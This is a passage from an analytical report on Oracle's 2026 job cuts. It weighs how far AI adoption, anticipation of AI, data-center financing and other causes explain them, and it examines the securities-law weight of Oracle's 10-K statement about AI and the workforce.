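Oracle's sentence about AI refers to AI it uses in its own operations, so replacement fits it well. Anticipation may also fit, because if Oracle introduced a tool and shrank a team before it knew how well the tool worked, adopting AI still resulted in a reduction. Financing doesn't fit any natural reading of the sentence, because Oracle builds its data centers mainly for customers.

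Press coverage often conflates AI adoption with AI spending. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) concluded from Oracle's statement about AI adoption that other companies would find it harder to pretend their layoffs and their AI spending were unrelated. But Oracle's statement said that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, and did not connect the reduction to AI spending.

A single job cut can also have several causes. Suppose an executive has to save money and picks a team that can manage with fewer people because it uses AI coding tools. The executive wouldn't have cut that team without the tools, or any team without the need to save money. Both causes were necessary, so the shares attributed to each don't have to add up to 100%.

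### Has AI taken over the work?

The best evidence for replacement is what Oracle's executives said about programmers. In March, Oracle announced that coding tools had let it shrink its product development teams and that it was building applications for more industries at a lower cost. CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings* (2026) reported an example from that day's earnings call, a website generator that Oracle had used to build Oracle.com. Chief executive Mike Sicilia said that smaller engineering teams with AI coding tools were building such products. The generator is a real product, but CRN's account has no figures for how many people built it or how many Oracle would have needed before it had the tools.

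The June earnings call added little on this question. Co-chief executive Clayton Magouyrk said that AI coding tools had "completely changed the game" and that Oracle's own demand for them was not slowing, according to Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*, a machine-made transcript that misspells both chief executives' names. Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, credited "efficiency actions" with reducing operating costs but did not connect them with AI. Nobody on the call mentioned layoffs, although Oracle had carried out its largest round of the year during the quarter under discussion.

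These claims are mostly about people who write software. Research and development lost about 7,000 employees, a third of the company's net reduction. Even if coding tools caused all of those losses, the other two-thirds would need another explanation.

The similar size of the cuts across departments also counts against the theory that AI replaced these workers. Research and development shrank by 14%, and the rest of the company by 12.5%. If coding tools had been the main cause, research and development should have shrunk much more than the other departments, because it uses them most. The difference of 1.5 percentage points comes to about 750 jobs, but Oracle rounds its headcounts, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to more than twice that.

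That comparison could understate the effect of AI for two reasons. Other departments may also have used AI to cut jobs, which would make them a poor baseline. And Oracle was developing many new products, so without AI coding tools it might have added programmers instead of keeping their number level.

The back office offers another check. Oracle sells AI agents for finance and personnel departments, and Sicilia told analysts that its agents could "reason, decide and execute work". Oracle's own finance, legal, personnel and IT staff are the employees it counts under general and administrative, where headcount fell by 8%, less than the company average. So if the agents were replacing many of Oracle's own office workers, it doesn't show in the headcount yet. (With only about 12,000 people there at the start of the year, rounding makes even the 8% uncertain.)

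Few reports identify specific jobs lost to AI. The Next Web relayed a Time story that automated systems, supervised by three senior architects, had taken over the work of a unit of 47 database administrators in Austin. It could not confirm this from Oracle's disclosures. If the story is accurate, it is a clear case of replacement, but those 47 jobs make up about 0.2% of the reduction.

### Did Oracle cut jobs ahead of the technology?

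The main evidence that Oracle was acting at least partly on a forecast is Ford's March report that some of the planned cuts would affect roles the company expected to shrink because of AI. Ford did not say how many jobs were involved, and Oracle never confirmed the report.

On the day of a layoff, outsiders can't tell whether AI is already doing the work or the company only expects it to. The difference shows up later, in whether the company hires again, pays contractors to do the work, or serves its customers more slowly.

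Oracle's services business, which does consulting and technical work for customers, provides a small clue. In fiscal 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates, it spent $54 million less on employees and $37 million more on outside contractors, while its revenue grew by 8%. About two-thirds of what it saved on employees therefore went to contractors. The contractors may have done different work from the people who left, but the figures look more like outsourcing than automation.

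Services is only one part of the company, and Oracle gives no such breakdown for programmers. A similar shift among programmers would suggest that Oracle had cut jobs faster than its tools allowed. If there was no such shift, the March claim that fewer people were building more software would be more convincing.

### Were the cuts meant to pay for data centers?

Oracle certainly needed money. The table shows how far its spending outran the cash it earned, using figures from the annual report.

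| In $ billion | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Capital spending | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Senior notes issued | 14.0 | 43.0 |
| Interest expense | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending, which at Oracle goes mostly to data centers and their equipment. Senior notes are bonds. Oracle also raised $5 billion by selling preferred stock, and finished the year with $130 billion of debt. Beyond that debt, it had committed to $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers.

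The spending has since accelerated. In June, Maxson told analysts to expect a net cash outlay of around $70 billion for capital spending in fiscal 2027, after subtracting $20 billion to $25 billion in customer prepayments and timing effects. Oracle reported capital spending of $28.5 billion in the first three months of that year, half the total for all of fiscal 2026, and sold $20 billion of new shares in the same quarter.

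The timing of the cuts fits a cash shortage fairly well. Free cash flow was −$10.0 billion in the quarter to November and −$11.5 billion in the quarter to February, the worst two quarters of the year. The largest layoffs followed on 31 March. The restructuring plan dates from the summer of 2025, when free cash flow was close to zero, but by then Oracle could expect large bills for data centers. According to Magouyrk, it contracted four of its five largest data center sites between August and October 2025.

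But the savings are small compared with the planned spending. The fall in three of Oracle's expense lines after the cuts was worth about $1.6 billion a year, or roughly 2% of the $70 billion. TD Cowen's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion, which looks too high, would still cover only 11% to 14%.

Between June and August 2026, the three expense lines fell by $389 million from a year earlier, less than the $505 million increase in Oracle's interest expense.

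In fiscal 2026, the layoffs probably used more cash than they saved. Oracle paid $1.3 billion under its restructuring plans, mostly as severance, and no department's expenses fell by more than $320 million. The cuts could therefore help raise money only in later years.

Financing could still have been a motive. A company short of cash may seek even minor savings, and Maxson said in June that Oracle wanted to keep its investment-grade credit rating, which makes borrowing cheaper. Ford's report also tied the cuts to the need to manage cash. Oracle listed "resource redeployment" alongside cost savings among the benefits it hoped to get from restructurings. The need for money may well have affected how many people Oracle cut and when, but the layoffs can't have paid for a large part of the data centers.

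### Causes other than AI

In the filing, Oracle gave several reasons besides AI for its workforce adjustments. The best documented is its shift to cloud products. Revenue from new software licenses fell by 9% in fiscal 2026, while cloud infrastructure revenue rose by 77%. A company that sells fewer licenses needs fewer people to sell them, whether or not it uses AI.

Sales and marketing may have lost a larger share of its staff than research and development because Oracle now needs fewer salespeople for each dollar of new business. Most of its growth came from renting out computing power, and much of its new business comes in very large contracts. In the quarter to May it signed $67 billion of contracts for AI infrastructure, according to Magouyrk. A few senior people can negotiate a contract worth billions, whereas selling databases to thousands of companies takes a big sales force. Oracle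 hasn't given this explanation, but it fits the figures and doesn't depend on AI tools having replaced any salespeople.

The MD&A passage that ties most of the plan's initiatives to cloud offerings counts against the idea that Oracle designed the plan mainly to replace people with AI. But Oracle had already used the same wording in its September 2025 quarterly report, before the biggest layoffs, and "cloud" is a broad term. It includes the data centers Oracle rents to AI developers, so moving money from other departments into the cloud is close to what critics mean when they say that Oracle is cutting payroll to pay for AI. The passage fits that explanation better than the sentence about AI adoption does.

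Acquisitions are another listed cause, and the most important is Cerner, which Oracle bought for $28.3 billion and built its Oracle Health division on. The Next Web reported TD Cowen's estimate that 8,000 to 10,000 people had lost their jobs at Oracle Health. If that is right, the division's job losses equal 38% to 48% of the company's net reduction. The estimate is somewhat doubtful, because TD Cowen's other figure, of up to 30,000 layoffs, looks too high and Oracle doesn't publish a headcount for the division.

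It is also hard to say what caused those cuts. Companies usually remove duplicate jobs after an acquisition, although by fiscal 2026 Oracle had owned Cerner for several years. Oracle was also about to replace Cerner's main product, a hospital records system, and announced in its June results that a "completely new AI version" would arrive soon (Oracle, 2026). The people who maintained the old system may no longer have been needed because the product was going away, rather than because AI was doing their work. But if AI coding tools let a small team write the new system, then AI doing people's work also contributed to the cuts.

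Oracle's leadership also changed. Magouyrk and Sicilia succeeded Safra Catz as chief executive in September 2025, and Mark Hura became head of the worldwide sales organization the same month. Maxson arrived in April 2026. New managers often reorganize the departments they take over, and sales lost a larger share of its staff than most departments did. But the restructuring plan was already under way when Catz stepped down, so the change of chief executive can't explain why it began, unless Magouyrk and Sicilia helped start it as presidents of the company, a position both had held since June. Bloomberg Law reported that some of the August 2025 cuts were based on performance, but there is no sign of how many.

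### What does spending by department show?

Oracle spent more on programmers in fiscal 2026, though one might expect it to spend less if AI were replacing them. Oracle reported that research and development expenses rose by $412 million, including a $234 million increase in employee-related costs. Sales and marketing expenses, by contrast, fell by $320 million, mainly because of lower employee-related costs.

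This increase conflicts much less than it seems to with what the executives said about coding tools. Of the $234 million, $167 million came from a rise in research and development's stock-based compensation, which is shares given to employees as part of their pay. The department's other employee costs rose by only about $67 million, less than 1% of its expenses.

Annual costs are also a poor measure of layoffs late in the year. A programmer laid off on 31 March had already been paid for ten months of fiscal 2026, so the layoff could save at most two months' pay that year. Severance doesn't offset the saving in these figures, because Oracle records it separately as a restructuring expense.

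More recent quarters are a better guide. The table shows the change in each department's expenses from the same period a year earlier.

| | Fiscal 2026 | March to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | −4% | −10% | −12% |
| Research and development | +4% | −2% | −4% |
| Services | 0% | +1% | −4% |
| General and administrative | +1% | −5% | 0% |

Research and development spending began to fall once the March layoffs took effect, but much less than sales and marketing spending. Excluding stock-based compensation, research and development spending was 6% lower between June and August than a year earlier, while sales and marketing spending was 13% lower.

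The department's costs fell only 6%, though it had lost 14% of its people. Oracle may have cut mostly lower-paid staff, such as junior programmers or those in lower-wage countries, or it may have raised pay for those who stayed. The baseline is also slightly off, because some people had already left by the summer of 2025. The expense line also includes more than pay. In fiscal 2026, computer equipment costs in research and development rose by $132 million. Some of that increase could be from running AI tools, which would mean Oracle was replacing programmers with computing power, but it could just as well be from ordinary testing equipment.

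The spending figures are therefore consistent with AI replacing a moderate number of programmers. They are less consistent with AI coding tools causing most of the year's cuts, because the deepest savings are in sales, and Oracle's executives made no comparable claim about that department.

Oracle's revenue per employee rose by 35%, from about $354,000 to $478,000, using the headcount at the end of each year. The rise mainly reflects growth in cloud infrastructure rather than higher productivity. Oracle earns money in that business by renting out machines, and adding more of them requires few additional people. Cloud infrastructure brought in most of the extra revenue, and without it revenue grew by only 4%.

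### Is Oracle using AI as an excuse?

"AI washing" of layoffs means blaming AI for job cuts that have mainly other causes. A company can be tempted to do this because cutting jobs after hiring too many people, or because its data centers cost more than it earns, makes it look as if it is in trouble. If it says instead that AI now does the work, it looks modern and efficient, and investors may expect higher profits.

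Oracle has another reason to exaggerate, since it sells AI and its claims about how much work AI does at the company are also arguments for buying its products or shares. In March, its executives were responding to investors' fears that AI would make subscription software obsolete, a scenario nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse" (from SaaS, software as a service). CRN quoted Larry Ellison as saying that Oracle's coding tools were why it expected the SaaSpocalypse to hit other companies. In June, Magouyrk cited Oracle's own demand for coding tools as evidence that demand for AI infrastructure would last.

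On the other hand, a company that wanted to use AI as an excuse would presumably do so when people were asking for an explanation. Oracle did not mention AI in the quoted parts of its layoff emails in March or September. It declined to comment to reporters, and on the June call Maxson spoke of efficiency without crediting AI. Oracle's broadest statement on the subject is one sentence in a long list of risks, next to warnings about damaged morale and lost expertise, which would be an odd place to boast about AI.

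Companies can also have reasons to play down AI's role, since telling employees that software is replacing them hurts morale and may attract political attention. The Next Web argued that this is the more common habit, and that most companies call layoffs "restructuring" and describe AI as a help to workers. On this view, Oracle's sentence about AI is unusually candid, and its vaguer statements are misleading.

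Neither view can be tested without a figure for AI's share of the cuts. Oracle didn't give one in its annual report, so it can't have inflated that share there. The March statement about smaller teams is a better candidate for AI washing, because Oracle made it to investors three weeks before the layoffs and framed it as good news. Even there, the fault is more likely one of emphasis. Oracle may have described a real change in how it writes software while leaving out its need for cash, which was already obvious.

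### How wide is the plausible range?

The answer depends on assumptions about how many jobs Oracle cut because AI had taken over the work, and how many it cut early because it expected AI to do so. Jobs that Oracle cut only to save money for data centers don't count.

| Assumption | Jobs due to AI | Share of the net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| AI explains only the part of the fall in research and development that exceeds the fall elsewhere | 750 | 4% |
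| AI explains the whole fall in research and development, and nothing else | 7,000 | 33% |
| AI explains everything except TD Cowen's estimate for Oracle Health | 11,000 to 13,000 | 52% to 62% |

The last assumption attributes too much of the reduction to AI, because it leaves no room for the shift to cloud products, new management or poor performance, and the decline in sales staff can be explained well without AI. The first probably attributes too little, because it assumes AI had no effect outside research and development. A share between 5% and 35% seems most likely, but this is a judgment that one good disclosure could overturn. Because the 21,000 is a net figure, AI could have removed more jobs than the changes in headcount show.

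Including job cuts made to finance data centers would raise the share considerably. Someone who believes Oracle would have kept most of these people if it hadn't been building data centers could reasonably attribute nearly the whole reduction to AI. But that conclusion concerns the cost of the AI boom, and would hold even if Oracle's own employees had never used an AI tool.

Oracle could narrow the range with data it probably has. The most useful data would be the numbers of layoffs and new hires by job type and product, with a separate figure for Oracle Health. For programmers, Oracle could publish the size of comparable teams before and after they began using coding tools, along with some measure of their output. Company-wide spending on contractors would help show whether the work had gone to software or to other people. A count of eliminated positions that Oracle later refilled would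 also help show this, and it is the most direct way to tell whether the company cut too early.

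## Does a statement in an SEC filing carry more legal weight than one to the press?

Yes, but the difference is smaller than it may seem, because the main US rule against securities fraud applies to press statements as well as filings. A 10-K adds other kinds of liability and some extra checks, but these matter most for statements specific enough to be proved wrong, and Oracle's sentence about AI is not very specific.

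### The rule that covers both

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to "any person" using any means of interstate commerce, according to the current text in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. A remark to a reporter, a blog post and a 10-K can therefore all break the rule if they mislead people who trade the company's securities. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact.

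Investors can sue under the rule. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists what they have to prove:

- a material misstatement or misleading omission
- "scienter", which means an intent to mislead or deliberate recklessness about misleading people
- a connection between the statement and the purchase or sale of a security
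- reliance on the statement
- a financial loss
- loss causation, meaning that the misstatement caused the loss

An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Deliberate recklessness requires more than carelessness. It is an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the speaker knew of the danger of misleading investors or the danger was too obvious to miss.

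Congress made these suits harder to bring with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In their complaint, investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that support a strong inference of intent. That inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Most of the rulings discussed below decide only whether a complaint was detailed enough for the case to continue, not whether the company misled anyone.

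How concrete a statement is often matters more than where the company makes it. In *Constr. Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc* (2026), the finance chief of a vinyl figurine maker had told analysts that its inventory was "generally high quality". The Ninth Circuit called this puffery, or vague optimism that investors know to discount. It contrasted the remark with those in an earlier case against Forescout, whose executives had said on earnings calls that the number of experienced salespeople was "tracking very well" while the company was laying salespeople off. The court had allowed that suit because the executives gave concrete details that conflicted with what they knew.

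By this standard, Magouyrk's remark that AI coding tools had "completely changed the game" is close to puffery. Oracle's March claim that smaller groups could build more software is more concrete, even though it appeared in a results release. The annual report's statement that AI adoption reduced the workforce is concrete in one respect, because it is either true or false.

A press statement can be harder to connect to someone who knew it was false. One claim in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (9th Cir. 2023) concerned a spokesperson who told journalists that an internal investigation had found no wrongdoing by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data. The court upheld the dismissal of that claim because the investors couldn't show that the unidentified spokesperson knew otherwise. A 10-K at least names the executives who signed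 it.

### What a 10-K adds

Section 18 of the Exchange Act also creates liability for false or misleading statements in documents filed with the SEC, such as Oracle's 10-K. It doesn't cover documents that are only "furnished" to the SEC, as earnings releases attached to a Form 8-K usually are. An investor suing under Section 18 doesn't have to prove intent, but defendants can avoid liability by proving that they acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was false.

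Investors suing under Section 18 must show that they actually relied on the statement when they traded, and that it affected the price. Few people could credibly say that they bought Oracle shares because of one sentence on page 22. Section 18 suits are fairly rare, partly for this reason.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report, a requirement that doesn't apply to press interviews. They confirm that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. This certification covers the risk factors as well as the accounts. At Oracle, both chief executives and the finance chief must provide it. In a separate certification, executives vouch for the company's finances, and they face criminal penalties if they knowingly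 do so falsely.

The words "to their knowledge" give top executives considerable room to say they didn't know a report was wrong, because they depend on what their staff tell them. But an executive who has certified a report can't easily claim never to have seen it. Funko's chief executive and finance chief had certified the reports in question and attended monthly meetings about inventory. The Ninth Circuit held that a judge or jury could find it absurd to believe they didn't know their statements were misleading.

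The audit is good evidence for the costs in Note 7 but weak evidence that AI caused any of them. It covers that note but not the risk factors, which the auditor reads mainly for conflicts with the accounts. Even in Note 7, an auditor concentrates on the accounting, such as whether Oracle recorded its severance in the right period and whether it still owed $567 million. The accounting would be the same if Oracle had laid off the same people for another reason.

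The strictest liability comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to registration statements, the documents a company files to sell securities to the public. Large companies usually incorporate their 10-K into these documents by reference, so a false statement in the 10-K also counts as a false statement in the registration statement. Buyers who can trace their securities to the offering don't have to prove intent, and most don't have to prove they relied on the statement. If the statement was false and material, the company itself has few defenses, though it can reduce damages by showing that something else caused the loss.

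Section 11 could matter for Oracle because the company raises a lot of money from investors. Oracle identified itself on the cover of the 10-K as a "well-known seasoned issuer", a status that lets large companies register securities in advance and sell them at short notice. Oracle issued $43 billion of notes in fiscal 2026, before the June report, so the AI sentence could not have misled the buyers. A Section 11 claim based on the sentence is more likely for the $20 billion of shares Oracle sold between June and August 2026, but it depends on the dates of the sales and the terms of the offering documents.

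The table compares four kinds of statement. In the Section 11 row, "yes" assumes that Oracle incorporated the 10-K into an offering.

| | Remark to a reporter | Earnings release | AI sentence | Note 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 18 | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Executives certify it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor covers it | No | No | No | Yes |
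| Section 11 | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

### Did the rules require Oracle to mention AI?

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what companies must disclose in a 10-K, apart from the financial statements. Three of its items could have applied to the job cuts, but none clearly required Oracle to say that AI adoption had reduced its workforce.

Item 101 requires a company to describe its business, including its number of employees and any measures it focuses on in managing them, where these are material to understanding the business. This is why Oracle reported that it had 141,000 employees. The item doesn't require a company to explain why its headcount changed or to report how many people it hired and laid off.

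Under Item 105, a company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The disruption from losing 13% of a workforce may well qualify. But Oracle could probably have met this requirement with a general warning about restructurings, like the one it gave in 2025, without naming AI as a cause.

Item 303, which governs the MD&A, covers known trends that "have had or that are reasonably likely to have" a material effect on revenue or income. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes this wording in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). If AI were steadily lowering Oracle's labor costs, that could be such a trend.

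Three of Oracle's expense lines were recently falling at a rate of about $1.6 billion a year. If AI accounted for 5% to 35% of that, the likely range for its share of the job cuts, it would save Oracle roughly $80 million to $560 million a year, or at most about 0.8% of its $67.4 billion in revenue. The saving would be a larger share of profit, and a small effect can be material if investors have reason to expect it to grow, so this rough calculation doesn't settle whether the saving is material.

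Oracle didn't mention AI in the MD&A paragraphs on restructuring, possibly because it didn't consider the effect material or thought the reference to Note 7 was enough.

The rule against fraud better explains the sentence, or at least its past tense. Oracle was free to leave AI out of that risk factor. But if it had warned that AI might reduce its workforce when it knew this had already happened, it could have been accused of a half-truth.

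### Risks that have already happened

Investors have brought a series of lawsuits over warnings that something could happen when it already had. For example, a company might warn that its warehouse could flood when the warehouse is already under water. The warning is literally true, but most readers would assume that the warehouse was dry.

In the Alphabet case, the company had discovered that a bug in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private information for three years. An internal memo warned of serious consequences if the public found out. Alphabet's next two quarterly reports did not mention the bug and reported no material changes to the company's risk factors, which included a warning that privacy concerns could harm it. The Ninth Circuit allowed the investors' claim over these reports to proceed, holding that a warning that risks "could" or "may" occur is misleading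 when the company knows they already have. Alphabet objected that it had fixed the bug, but the court did not think the fix undid the damage to users' trust.

The court distinguished an earlier case against Tesla. Investors in that case had argued that Tesla's statements about the future concealed its current problems, but they lost because Tesla had acknowledged that it was already having such problems.

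Facebook's 2016 annual report raised a similar issue. It warned that third parties could misuse users' data, but investors who sued said Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had done so. After the press exposed the affair in March 2018, the stock lost nearly 18% in a week. Two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel held that the investors could sue over the warning, even if Facebook hadn't yet known of any harm to its reputation. The report's admission that Facebook's systems had been hacked didn't help the company, because an admission about the past has to concern the same risk, and Cambridge Analytica hadn't hacked anything.

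The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. The Justice Department supported the investors, arguing in a brief that risk factors can falsely imply that a risk has not yet materialized. But on 22 November 2024, the Court dismissed the appeal in a one-sentence order, *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, as "improvidently granted", which means that it should not have taken the case. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

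Seven months earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had held unanimously in Macquarie that a "pure omission" cannot support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b), even if Item 303 required the disclosure. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. Its stock fell 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage. Under the ruling, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still enforce Item 303.

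Oracle therefore ran little risk under this rule when it declined to answer reporters' questions about layoffs in March 2026. Its autumn 2025 descriptions of the restructuring plan, which didn't mention AI, are slightly easier to challenge. If AI was already one of the plan's aims, an investor could call them half-truths. But the descriptions also referred vaguely to other activities, which could include AI, and the investor would still have to show that the omission was material and deliberate.

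Two rulings from 2026 help show how far the doctrine goes. Funko had warned that it "could have excess inventory". According to the complaint, unsellable figurines already filled a quarter of one of its warehouses. The company had even included a past example in the warning, a $16.8 million write-down in 2019, but that wasn't an admission of its current trouble. The Ninth Circuit allowed this claim in February. When it refused to rehear the case in September, it added that the harms "had already happened and were ongoing". (Funko was also struggling to install business software from Oracle, but the court found its warnings about that upgrade were not false.)

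The other ruling, from July, went in the company's favor. The law firm Alston & Bird's advisory *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026) describes a suit against the solar company SunPower. SunPower had warned that component failures could hurt its business, and later took a charge of about $27 million to replace cracking connectors. The investors lost because, in the court's view, a risk materializes only once the company knows about it, and they couldn't plausibly allege that anyone at SunPower knew about the defect when it issued the warnings.

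Courts disagree about these cases. Alston & Bird report that the Second and Ninth Circuits accept such claims in principle, while the Sixth Circuit doubts that a reasonable investor would infer anything about the present from a warning about the future. Alphabet described a split among six circuits in an unsuccessful petition to the Supreme Court. Oracle is headquartered in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, so a court there wouldn't have to follow the Ninth. But investors can often choose where to sue, and Oracle also does business in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

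These cases encourage companies to use wording like "have resulted, and may continue to result", which discloses that the risk has already materialized, so nobody can accuse Oracle of presenting it as hypothetical. This legal motive doesn't make the statement less likely to be true. If anything, Oracle would have had less reason to write "have resulted" if it knew of no job cuts resulting from AI adoption, because "may result" would have been safe and accurate.

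### The safe harbor, clause by clause

US law gives companies some protection when they talk about the future. Under the safe harbor in the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company isn't liable in a private suit for a forward-looking statement if any one of these conditions holds:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful warnings about what could turn out differently.
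- The statement was immaterial.
- The investor fails to prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

"Have resulted" gets no such protection because it describes the past. At the beginning of the 10-K, Oracle excluded "statements of historical fact" from the statements it called forward-looking.

"May continue to result" refers to the future, and Oracle lists "may" and "continues" among the words that signal a forward-looking statement. But the legal definition depends on a statement's content, not on these words. It mainly covers financial projections, management's plans and objectives, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind them. Further job cuts due to AI could count as a plan for future operations, although a statement that cuts are merely possible fits that category weakly.

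"May continue" would be difficult to prove false, because even if no more AI cuts follow, the statement was still true when Oracle made it. The more promising claim would be that Oracle had already approved a further round of AI cuts in June and described it as merely possible. Oracle might then invoke the safe harbor. Funko tried this with its inventory warnings, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that they were not forward-looking. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, predicted that this part of the decision would be controversial.

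By contrast, Oracle's statement that it "will continue to make" workforce adjustments under its restructuring plan fits the definition well because it describes what management plans to do.

The U.S. Code's safe harbor for forward-looking statements excludes financial statements prepared under US accounting rules, so it doesn't cover Note 7, including Oracle's estimate that the plan would cost up to $2.1 billion. A parallel section has the same exclusion for claims under the Securities Act. Oracle raised the estimate to about $2.8 billion in September, but the increase alone doesn't make it liable, since an honest estimate can turn out too low. An investor would need evidence that Oracle already expected the higher cost in June.

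The safe harbor doesn't require a company to update a forward-looking statement, so it wouldn't have required Oracle to correct "may continue" if AI had stopped reducing the company's workforce in July. It also applies only to private suits, so it doesn't prevent the SEC from bringing a case.

Risk factors also help protect forecasts that executives make elsewhere. An executive who makes a forecast on an earnings call can qualify for the safe harbor by warning listeners that results may differ and referring them to a written document that lists the risks, commonly the company's 10-K. A long list of risks is therefore legally useful even if few investors read it, and a company has little to lose by adding another sentence.

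### A lawsuit over the AI sentence

Suppose AI caused only 200 of Oracle's job cuts, and internal records show this. An investor reads the 10-K, concludes that Oracle has learned to run its business with far fewer people, and buys 100 shares at $200. A year later someone leaks the records, and the stock falls to $190. The investor has lost $1,000 and sues under Rule 10b-5.

The investor would probably lose on the first element, a false or misleading statement. Oracle wrote that AI had resulted in reductions, and 200 job cuts are reductions. The investor could argue that the sentence was a half-truth because it concealed how few jobs were involved. But Oracle gave no figure and, just before that sentence, listed several other reasons for adjusting its workforce. A court might well find that the investor had assumed a number Oracle never gave. The claim would be much stronger if the records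 showed that AI had led to no job cuts, because the sentence would then be false.

The investor and Oracle would also dispute materiality. The investor would argue that AI's share of the cuts mattered a great deal, because savings from AI might continue in later years and would suggest that the AI tools Oracle sells work. Oracle would reply that investors already knew the headcount and the restructuring costs, and that the cause of the cuts didn't change either figure.

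To show scienter, the investor would need facts suggesting that Oracle's executives knew how small the number was and meant to mislead people, or were deliberately reckless. The leaked records would help only if they had reached somebody responsible for the 10-K before 22 June. Oracle could offer the fairly convincing innocent explanation that its lawyers added a cautious sentence to a list of risks.

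The investor bought shares, so the connection with a purchase is easy to show. The investor can usually show reliance too, because courts generally presume that investors in widely traded stocks relied on a market price that reflected the company's public statements. The company can try to prove that the statement did not affect the price.

Loss causation is harder to prove if other news came out at the same time. If Oracle had also announced higher data center spending on the day of the leak, and that explained $7 of the $10 fall, the investor could claim only $3 a share, or $300. Oracle won a case on this issue in 2010, when the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment in its favor. According to the court's Facebook opinion, investors accused Oracle of misrepresenting the quality of its Suite 11i software, but the evidence showed that the market attributed Oracle's disappointing earnings to deals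 lost in a weakening economy, not to the alleged fraud.

Someone who bought shares in an offering that incorporated the 10-K could sue under Section 11 without proving scienter. The buyer would still have to show that the sentence was false or misleading, or that Oracle omitted a material fact that the rules required it to disclose. On the second ground, the buyer could argue that Item 303 required Oracle to disclose how little AI had contributed. That argument would avoid the limit in Macquarie, but it is doubtful that the absence of a large AI effect counts as a known trend.

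Most of the people who lost their jobs couldn't sue under any of these provisions. Only people who bought or sold Oracle's securities can bring a private claim under Rule 10b-5, so a former employee would have no case based only on a belief that the company had wrongly blamed AI.

The SEC can act without proving that any investor relied on a statement or lost money. But according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a post on the securities law site TheCorporateCounsel.net, claims about hypothetical risk factors are unlikely to be a high priority for the agency at present. If so, a challenge is more likely to come from private investors, whose case would be weak.

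### How much credence does the filing add?

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Facebook in its appeal, argued that risk factor disclosures are inherently forward-looking and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about past events. This argument is reasonable for a warning that something "could" happen, but much weaker for Oracle's sentence, which explicitly describes something that has happened.

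A better reason for doubt is that companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves. Within days of the Alphabet ruling, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies in *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* to consider a disclaimer that listing a risk doesn't mean it hasn't already occurred. Oracle went further by confirming that AI had reduced its workforce. But a cautious lawyer might recommend saying so based on a few examples, without asking anyone to count the jobs.

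The law also puts more pressure on companies to disclose problems than to avoid exaggerating them. Investors who lose money often complain that a company hid bad news, but rarely that it warned them too much. Oracle therefore had good reason to disclose real AI cuts, but less reason to keep readers from overestimating them. An exaggerated claim about AI could still get a company sued if it raised the share price, but Oracle avoided most of that risk by not giving a number.

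The filing should make readers more confident that AI eliminated some jobs at Oracle, because executives had to certify the report and the safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not protect false claims about the past. Someone who was 90% sure after the company's March statement about smaller programming teams might reasonably be 97% or 98% sure after the 10-K.

The filing adds almost no evidence about how many jobs AI replaced, so it should barely change the estimate of AI's share. A press release stating that AI had replaced 3,000 programmers would carry fewer legal risks but be more useful evidence, because Rule 10b-5 would still apply to it and former employees, investors and journalists could check the figure.

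## How do other companies' filings describe job cuts and AI?

Oracle's statement was unusual, but it wasn't the first of its kind. Four months earlier, the payments company Block had told shareholders in a letter, much more bluntly, that AI let it manage with fewer people, and had said how many jobs it was cutting. Block was more cautious in its annual report, so Oracle's statement was the most candid only when compared with other annual reports.

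The Next Web called Oracle's disclosure a rare case of a major technology company using a securities filing, rather than an earnings call, to argue that AI replaces jobs. CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* also called such disclosures rare. Neither article compared Oracle's wording with another company's filing.

Companies' statements linking job cuts to AI fall roughly into three categories: replacement (AI now does the work), anticipation (the company expects AI to do it) and financing (the cuts free up money for AI). Many statements about job cuts don't mention AI. Some companies make different claims about the same cuts in different documents.

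### Block's three accounts of the same cuts

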